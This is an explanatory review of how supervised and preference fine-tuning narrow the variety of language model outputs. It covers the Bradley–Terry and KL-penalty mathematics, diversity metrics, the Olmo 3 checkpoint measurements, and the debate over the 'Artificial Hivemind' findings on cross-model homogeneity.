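# Why preference fine-tuning pulls model outputs toward the median, and whether that matters for alignment

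## What is preference fine-tuning, and what could "toward the median" mean?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in the training of AI assistants in which a language model learns from judgements of which of two answers is better. It comes after the model has learned to write by predicting text, and it does much to turn a program that continues documents into one that answers questions helpfully. Users and researchers have noticed that finished assistants tend to give similar and predictable answers when asked the same open question several times, apparently as a side effect of this training. One way to describe this is that the training pulls a model's outputs toward the median. Whether that is right, and in what sense, depends on how the training works.

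### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In pretraining, it learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model. Given the line "Tell me a joke about coffee", a base model may continue with a joke or with five more requests for jokes, because both are plausible. It also reproduces the range of its sources, including bad ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good assistant should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. The later stages of training are therefore meant to narrow the range of outputs somewhat.

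The classic recipe for those stages comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained the model to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked different model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

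Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

### Rewards, penalties and the best possible outcome

A comparison records only which answer won. To get scores out of such records, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden reward r and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

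P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that this formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The reinforcement learning step then looks for the distribution of answers, p, that maximises

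average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

p₀ is the distribution the model starts from, normally that of the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution p has moved from p₀. It is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the answers y that the new model gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues add a practical reason for the penalty, which is that a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from.

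With the penalty in place, the best possible distribution has a simple closed form:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of an answer is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For two answers Z cancels, and, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show, the odds between them depend only on their starting odds, the reward gap and β:

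p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the coffee prompt to illustrate lost variety. Suppose a model knows only two of the paper's jokes. In one, the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. The other asks what you call sad coffee and answers "Depresso". The model starts out telling the mugging joke 70% of the time and the depresso joke 30%. Raters choose the depresso joke in 60 out of 100 comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula puts its reward about 0.41 higher. If β is 1, the odds of the depresso joke grow by a factor of 1.5 and its share rises from 30% to 39%. If β is 0.1, the same gap counts ten times as much in the exponent, so the odds grow by a factor of about 58 and the share rises to 96%, even though the raters' preference is just as mild.

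In this example the rarer joke won. The formula favours familiar answers only through p₀. Any further push toward them would have to come from the rewards, and so from the raters.

### Other routes to an assistant

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a great deal of sampling during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, avoids both by running the closed-form solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

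r(y) = β × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β × log Z

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the reward gap. Bradley–Terry depends only on that gap, so the comparisons can train the language model directly. Each comparison raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a larger correction when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same target distribution, and β plays the same role in both.

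Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. The reward is a fixed amount for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Raters' preferences don't affect the score, so they are not the direct cause of any loss of variety at this stage.

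Recent open models are trained with several of these methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline of SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But the developers of Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), put reinforcement learning before DPO. Other models can also write the examples or make the judgements in place of people. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering learned at the SFT stage from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and that a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs for the conversational version. An assistant's habits can therefore come from any of the stages, or from another model whose output it learned to imitate.

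### How the narrowing came to notice

An early and influential description of the problem attributed it to the wrong stage of training. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by Janus, the pseudonym of a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer to this question. It gave many of the individual tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Janus called this pattern mode collapse, after a fault of image-generating networks. The term now covers any concentration of a model's answers on one or a few of the acceptable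 ones.

Janus also tried to fix this by raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text followed the same template until it degenerated into nonsense, which happened quickly. When Janus edited the reply halfway through, the continuation often drifted back to the same ending, in one case word for word. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also gives a more extreme example, reported second-hand. Researchers at OpenAI had trained a model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and whatever story it began, it ended up describing a wedding party.

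The post originally blamed RLHF in both its title and text. Within two weeks, Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which said that text-davinci-002 had not been trained by RLHF. A reader then pointed to documentation in which OpenAI described the method as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. The observations still hold, but they are evidence about SFT on selected examples. However, another reader reported hearing from Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models. If some of those had gone through RLHF, SFT may only have passed on behavior that RLHF created.

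The behaviour persists. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, asked to choose evenly among several options, pick the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the favoured option is so much more likely than the others that no temperature the providers allow would make the choices even.

### Four claims in one phrase

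A median requires an ordering, and answers can be ordered in several ways. "Toward the median" can mean that answers to the same prompt differ less from one another (narrower spread), that they are closer to what is common in ordinary text (typicality), that excellent answers have disappeared along with bad ones (middling quality), or that answers suit the larger group of raters better and the smaller group worse (majority taste). These often occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

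The coffee joke shows that outputs can have a narrow spread without being typical. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model gives the mugging joke five times out of five, which shows only that the spread is narrow. If the model had instead given their joke that cold brew is coffee on a gap year all five times, the spread would be just as narrow, but the joke would be less usual and might well be better.

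A model might instead draw on two hundred well-worn coffee puns, some of them very good, and rarely repeat itself. Its answers would have become more typical without becoming less varied. Detecting this requires a measure of how usual a text is, and Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model assigns to it.

Outputs could also move toward the median in quality. Suppose training removes a model's worst jokes and its few brilliant ones, and replaces them with fresh, competent jokes of every kind. Counting distinct jokes or testing for familiarity would not detect the loss. The average rating would even rise if there had been more bad jokes than brilliant ones, as there usually are. InstructGPT's 85% win rate is therefore strong evidence that preference fine-tuning did not make typical answers worse, but it doesn't show whether the best answer in a hundred got better or worse.

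"Toward the median" could mean toward majority taste. Suppose 60% of raters like puns and 40% like deadpan remarks, and a model that used to tell four deadpan jokes for every pun now tells four puns for every deadpan joke. The mixture is exactly as varied as before, and the puns may be original and excellent, but most of the jokes now suit the majority instead of the minority.

"Majority" is only roughly the right word. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that RLHF usually merges many annotators' comparisons into one numerical score per answer, and the merging follows a voting rule that nobody explicitly chose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies the rule behind Bradley–Terry fitting as the Borda count, in which an answer earns a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks below it. If 60 raters rank three jokes in the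 order P, Q, R and 40 rank them Q, R, P, then P beats Q by 60 votes to 40, but Q collects 140 points to P's 120 and gets the higher reward. Q is a compromise that nobody ranks last, so it is arguably closer to a "median" than the majority's favourite is. The fitted reward model can even fail to reproduce a preference that every voter shares, as in a case from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) where rewards are restricted to a simple linear form.

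*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. In theory, a 60–40 split should produce a small reward gap, as in the two-joke example. The annotators are also few and not chosen to represent the public. Ouyang and colleagues say their method fits the model to a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. According to the figure Korbak and colleagues quote, members of that group agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons.

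### How researchers measure variety

Narrower spread is the easiest of the four claims to test because it requires only a batch of answers to the same prompt. The simplest measures are based on wording. They divide the number of distinct short word sequences (n-grams) in the batch by the total number of sequences, so repeated phrases lower the score.

Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar content close together, and the score is the average distance between pairs. Measuring wording rather than meaning can reverse a conclusion. For stories written to a prompt, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reasoning version had a far higher wording score than the base model (0.80 against 0.23) but a far lower embedding distance (0.20 against 0.54), which means its stories were more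 varied in wording but more similar in content.

An average distance is hard to interpret, and it rises more and more slowly as variety grows. If a batch divides evenly into ten groups of identical answers, with nothing in common between groups, the average distance is 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1; with twenty groups it is 0.95. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) therefore borrowed the idea of an effective number of species from ecology. Their score takes a table of similarities between all pairs of answers, divides it by the number of answers, and computes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues. The score is 10 for the ten groups, 20 for the twenty, and 1 for the mugging joke told five times. It depends on the similarity measure used, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it together with a measure of quality.

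Where answers can be right or wrong, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard way of estimating it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021): sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

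where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Pass@k mixes quality with variety. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100% at every k, and one that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero however often it tries, so extra attempts help only when a model sometimes fails and its attempts differ.

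## How much variety is lost, at which stage, and was it worth keeping?

The early studies of lost variety covered only some of the training stages that turn a base model into an assistant, and their findings differed on which stage caused the loss.

### Early measurements

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to summarize Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF. They drew 16 summaries per post from each version, for 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike, measured by wording and by embedding distance. The two versions did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, which used a classifier to check whether statements in one summary contradicted or followed from statements in another.

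The reward model alone does not explain all of the lost variety. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike, as if the model had settled into one style. When Kirk and colleagues instead used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, the chosen summaries varied at least as much from post to post as ordinary SFT summaries. When they strengthened the KL penalty, which should have preserved variety, the summaries became both worse and less varied.

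These results are about summaries. In initial experiments on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspected this was because their measures suit short texts and the RLHF answers were longer. Another possible reason is that the SFT model had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI assistant, so its own answers may have lacked variety before RLHF began. The study could not show this because its comparisons started from the SFT model, not the base model.

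O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, tracked each fine-tuning step in a controlled setup and distinguished two kinds of diversity: how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token, and how much its finished answers differ. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. A model can spread its probability widely at almost every word and still end each story the same way, so which stage narrows the outputs depends partly on which kind of diversity one measures.

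*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) builds on an earlier experiment in which people twice picked the colour they most associated with each of a set of words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". A person's two picks differed less from each other than from other people's picks, as expected if individuals have settled associations of their own. Murthy and colleagues put the same question to ten models of 7 billion parameters, simulating 150 participants by giving the model different invented identities, unrelated text or a higher temperature. They scored the gap between the variation within individuals and the variation across the population. People scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower.

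In the second test, people and models judged which of two things is more similar to a third, for instance whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Their answers can be used to estimate how likely it is that a group holds more than one concept of the same thing. The estimate for people was 43% for animals and 69% for American politicians. The estimates for most models were much lower and generally did not rise for politicians.

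Preference-tuned models scored significantly lower than their counterparts on both tests, except for the Gemma models when Murthy and colleagues varied the temperature. However, the colour test had only three complete pairs, because two of the ten models gave too many invalid colours to use, and some pairs also differed in their SFT. Four of the five preference-tuned models had also learned from AI judgements, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of human raters. The largest gap in the data is between people and models, whether preference-tuned or not.

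### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

Finding where variety disappears requires comparing versions of the same model from every stage of its training. Olmo 3's developers published these intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Three belong to the Think line, which reasons before it answers, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL.

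The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, following instructions, story writing and contested questions of value. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, usually for about 500 prompts per task, and removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring. The table shows how much the average embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average.

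| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi Score, or effective number of different answers, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the final Think model's 16 answers had a Vendi Score of only 1.3.

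Variety of wording, by contrast, stayed roughly level or rose on many tasks, so varied wording with similar content also occurs outside Olmo 3's stories.

In the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than from the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of its variety, and the second round of SFT, on a new set of examples, reduced that loss to 38%. DPO then removed nearly all of the variety this round had restored.

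On one-sentence summaries of news articles, the Think model kept about 20% of the base model's variety after SFT and 14% after DPO. The Instruct model kept 63% after SFT and 18% after DPO. The two models ended with similar variety, but the Think model lost most of it while imitating examples during SFT, whereas the Instruct model lost more while learning from preferences during DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Think's examples came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) supports this explanation. It found that fine-tuning on machine-written text from diverse sources can preserve more of the variety in a model's outputs. The Olmo 3 comparison alone can't settle the question, because the Instruct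 data also left out the reasoning and added examples of function calls. Retraining an already narrowed model may also have its own effects.

### Is preference training the main culprit?

Preference training is not always the main cause of lost variety. In the Think line, SFT caused almost all of the loss, before any preference training began. This fits the corrected history of text-davinci-002, which gave repetitive answers after SFT on selected outputs.

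But the −4 for DPO in the Think line is weak evidence that DPO is harmless, because the model's 16 answers were already nearly the same and had little variety left to lose. Where SFT had left more variety, DPO removed 23 percentage points on average and up to 63 on a single task, predicting the output of short programs. So preference training can cause a large loss, though a large loss can also happen without it. Its share of the loss depends on the model's previous training, which may be why earlier papers traced the loss to different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that traced it to DPO in storytelling, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning.

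SFT could also have passed on narrowing that began in another model's training, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, was trained with reinforcement learning. We cannot tell from the Olmo 3 checkpoints how much of Think's narrowing came from its teachers and how much from SFT as a method.

In the last stage, both lines used RL with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, yet variety rose slightly in Think and fell slightly in Instruct. On GSM8K, the Instruct model lost 37% of the base model's variety at this stage alone, presumably because the reward favoured one reliable way of solving such problems.

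RL-Zero's 93% mostly reflects how little these models changed, so it doesn't show that a model can learn from rewards and stay varied. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. One RL-Zero model that trained longer on code did improve greatly, from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Its programs remained as varied overall as the base model's, but the correct ones were much more alike than the full set, so a good part of the variety came from failures.

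Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning first was narrowing the Think models' answers by making the models skip the reasoning and answer at once. They conclude that this restored no variety, and that the narrowing is therefore in the model's weights. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. When the final Think model skipped its reasoning, the distance between its summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. For two sets of news articles, it rose from about 0.09 to 0.22 on one and 0.17 on the other. The summaries also got worse. On one of the news sets, the share that an AI judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%. So at least for summaries, reasoning first does reduce variety, although much of the variety recovered by skipping it may consist of bad summaries.

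These results come from automated measurements of one family of small models. Embedding distance only approximates difference in meaning, and the Vendi Score here uses the same embeddings, so its agreement with the distances is not independent confirmation. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 cut the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average, which is small compared with a loss of 62%. Whether the same proportions hold for the largest commercial models is unknown, because their developers generally do not publish the intermediate checkpoints.

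### How much of the lost variety was error?

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, and there are more ways to be wrong than right. If training removes the mistakes, variety falls and nobody should regret it. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured the distance between all 16 answers, then between only the correct ones. Removing errors cannot explain any fall in distance among the correct answers.

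The share of the loss that was real narrowing varied by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions with a checkable requirement such as a word limit, and 57–64% in mathematics. It was 38% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and below 10% on HumanEval.

The figures for code are somewhat uncertain. The base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems, or about 23, at least once in 16 attempts, and the distance between correct answers can be computed only for problems with at least two correct answers. For MBPP, the average distances in the paper's appendix imply that closer to two-thirds of the loss was real narrowing. The contrast between IFEval and HumanEval is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the exact shares are not reliable.

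Even real narrowing can be small. On GSM8K, about half of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and these amounted to 1.7 effectively different solutions. Nearly all of the Think model's answers were correct, and they amounted to 1.3. A student who wants to see how a problem is solved loses little from this drop.

The loss of variety matters more to someone who samples repeatedly. In majority voting, a common technique, the user draws several answers and keeps the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%, because 16 nearly identical solutions contain hardly more information than one. A single answer from the Think model was still far more accurate than the base model's vote, so on these problems the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of variety.

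A fairer test of what variety is worth compares models that are equally accurate. Two of the models, an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning, each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as far apart, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The variety was useful here, but voting helps only if the most common answer tends to be right. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model, including the base model.

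### Better stories, and fewer different ones

Stories have no correct answer, so we can't use the same method to separate the removal of errors from other losses of variety. The final Think and Instruct models each won over 97% of comparisons with the base model, according to an AI judge (GPT-4.1 mini). But the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6, and the average distance between the stories fell by 63%.

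Most of the loss in variety and most of the gain in win rate had already happened by the end of SFT. At that point the Think model won 96.8% of its comparisons and had 2.9 effectively different stories, while the Instruct model won 93.1% and had 3.2. The later stages, including DPO, removed a little more variety and added at most about four points to the win rate. Preference training may have done little to improve the stories, or the base model may have been too weak an opponent to show the difference, since a 97% win rate has almost no room to rise.

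Like InstructGPT's win rate, this one reflects typical answers. The study doesn't compare the best base-model story with the best one from a finished assistant, so it doesn't show what happened to the high-reward tail, the small share of possible stories that are exceptionally good.

The loss is harder to defend as quality control on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes disputed moral and political topics, the Think model's answers lost 78% of their variety, but an AI judge still preferred them to the base model's in more than 90% of comparisons. According to the contradiction classifier, Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think was still expressing different positions or was just inconsistent. Their measures also cannot identify which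 opinions disappeared, so the loss is not evidence that the majority view displaced the others.

### Counting only the good answers

Another way to judge whether variety was worth keeping is to count only usable answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, using models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, some with 70 billion parameters. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that specified the form of the input but let the model decide what the program should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as having the same meaning if they returned the same output on every test input. This comparison requires neither embeddings nor an AI judge.

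The basic score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of programs written. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. One writes 10 valid programs, all different, while the other writes 28 valid programs, only 14 of them different. The second model repeats itself far more but gives the user 14 different valid programs instead of 10.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than SFT models, although their programs were less varied in wording and structure. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates, and their variety was about 1.3 standard deviations lower. They still scored higher overall because they produced enough additional valid programs to outweigh the repetition. Some of the preference-tuned models, from the Tulu 3 family, had also gone through RL after DPO,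 so the gain can't be attributed to preference judgements alone.

For stories, an AI judge rated both quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models wrote stories that were more alike than those of SFT models, but they again scored higher once quality counted. The scoring method makes this likely, because for each pair of stories it multiplies the two quality ratings together and then by how different the stories are. Two stories that each have a quality of 0.9 and are 20% different score 0.16, while two that each have a quality of 0.4 and are 60% different score 0.10. A model can therefore raise its score a good deal by writing better versions of similar stories.

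The programming result does not have this weakness, but its standard of quality is low. A valid program only has to run and return a value, so it may be trivial or pointless. By that standard, Shypula and colleagues show that preference-tuned models give users more distinct usable answers in a batch of 32. A stricter standard would change the count if the best ideas were among those that training made rare. A much larger batch could also change it, because a model that repeats itself runs out of new programs sooner.

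This and the Olmo 3 results explain how some researchers can call the narrowing harmful while others call it harmless. Training makes each attempt much more likely to produce a good answer, but it also makes the good answers more alike. Someone who reads one or a handful of answers mostly notices the improvement. For someone who needs many different good answers, whether training helps depends on how the two effects balance, which varies with the task.

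### Can supervised training match human variety?

Losing variety relative to a base model is not obviously a fault, because nothing makes the base model's spread the right one. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, instead compared models with the people whose answers they were supposed to imitate. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If 80% of a group answers yes to a question and 20% no, two members chosen at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The collision ratio divides the model's collision probability by the human one:

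R = collision probability of the model / collision probability of people

A model that answers yes 95% of the time has a collision probability of 0.905, which gives R = 1.33, so it is too uniform. If it answers yes only half the time, its collision probability falls to 0.5 and R to 0.74, so it is too varied. At R = 2, a model has half as many effective choices as the people it imitates.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Three models were too uniform on all three surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth started close to the human level. The researchers then trained the models on real respondents' answers with plain SFT. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model's median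 ratio was within 10% of the human level on every survey. With only a little training, though, the model that had started near the human level became more uniform on one survey, where its ratio rose to 2.2 before coming back down.

They repeated the test with programs that people had submitted to coding competitions and similar problem sets. Complete programs are almost never identical, so they measured the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. This time the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, and the two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. SFT on people's accepted solutions moved all four models toward the human level.

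The theory behind these results explains why SFT has no built-in tendency to raise or lower variety. A model that learns from a small sample picks up accidents of that sample, and on average this noise makes its answers more concentrated. Systematic error can raise or lower variety. For example, a model that has not yet learned that 80% of a group says yes may still be answering at random, which makes it more varied than the group. Both kinds of error shrink with more data. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's collision probability differs from people's by at most the square root of KL(p, q), where p is the distribution of people's answers and q is the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. SFT reduces this divergence, so a model that imitates people well enough must be about as varied as they are.

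This helps explain the 62% that Olmo 3's Think line lost during SFT. The variety of the examples seems to matter more than imitation itself, because imitation reproduces whatever spread the examples have. A student trained on two teacher models that tend to answer alike will also tend to give similar answers, while a model trained on thousands of survey respondents who disagree will give answers that vary about as much as theirs.

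A ratio of 1 shows only that the model's answers vary as much as the group's. In the example above, a model that says yes 20% of the time and no 80% of the time would match the group's variety but get its opinion backwards, so the researchers also checked how well the whole distribution fitted. In the survey test, people choose from a short list, so a few thousand answers can cover most of what they say. For essays or research ideas, a comparable sample of human answers would have to be far larger. In the programming comparison, the human programs had all passed their tests, but the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, so the measured variety may again include programs that do not work.

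## Do different models give the same answers?

A model's repetition would matter less if other models gave different answers. If one assistant always told the mugging joke and another always told the depresso joke, a user could hear both jokes by asking both assistants. How much variety users gain this way depends on how much the models' answers overlap, which measurements of a single model can't show.

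### The "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test. The researchers used GPT-4o to select 26,070 English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The selected requests, which they named Infinity-Chat, have many reasonable answers and no single correct one. For the main experiment, they took 100 of these requests and drew 50 answers to each from every model. The paper covers more than 70 models and presents detailed results for 25.

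Jiang and colleagues measured embedding similarity, which is 1 for texts with the same embedding and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and looked at the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer.

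In their main example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They found that the answers formed just two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

These results concern how little the answers vary. Jiang and colleagues did not study the quality of the answers. The river is a very old metaphor, which suggests that the answers are also typical, but the similarity scores don't measure how typical they are.

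### Reward models and divided raters

The second part of the study tested whether automated scores match human ratings of open-ended answers. Most preference datasets have only a few ratings per answer, but Jiang and colleagues collected 25 for each of 750 answers, and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average human rating with the scores of six reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers.

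The automated scores tracked human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good or when people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a reward model may score one of two equally good answers clearly higher, and that training then overvalues that answer. This is consistent with *Diverging Preferences*, which found overconfidence where annotators disagreed.

We should expect some of the drop even from a good reward model. If the average ratings of a group of answers hardly differ, a score has little to track, and an average over 25 raters is also less precise when they disagree. A useful comparison would be how well the average of half the raters predicts the average of the other half on the same answers. The result also can't show that reward models favour the majority's taste, because it compares their scores with an average over all raters.

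### What survived a re-examination

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the study's central results. They obtained the original answers of 43 models from Jiang and colleagues and collected 9,000 new answers from 15 models by asking for metaphors about time and 11 other topics.

They first had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer about time and note what it compared time to. In the original data, 90.2% of answers used a river, 4.5% used a thief, and 3.3% used weaving. In the new data, 80.5% used a river. The two clusters are therefore one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. This corrects the description but hardly weakens the case for homogeneity, because at the original rate two answers from different models would both mention a river about 81% of the time. However, time was one of the least varied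 of the 12 topics, so the example exaggerates how alike the answers usually are.

The more serious objection is to the comparison with unrelated requests. An answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief express different ideas, but they share a subject, a language, a format and roughly a length, all of which raise embedding similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas. The median was 0.72 when they identified such pairs by clustering the embeddings and 0.70 when they had Claude Fable 5 label the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

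Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for responses with different ideas, so part of the effect remains. But average scores for pairs of models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and responses with different ideas would average about as high as the low end of that range. An average near the low end is therefore not enough to show that two models had the same ideas.

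The count of eight models has a similar problem, because nobody knows what number 25 independent writers would produce. Complete separation would give one model, and random mixing about 22. The original study also has no human baseline for its requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might often choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

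They also dispute the proposed remedy. Jiang and colleagues had tried one alternative sampling method, min-p, found that it helped little, and concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, and that the original study did not test different prompts. In their own test, all five rewordings of the request made the embeddings more varied. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not measure quality.

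Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence fails to establish the effect, not that the effect is unreal. They even reproduced one of the original results with newer models, finding an average within-model similarity of 0.805.

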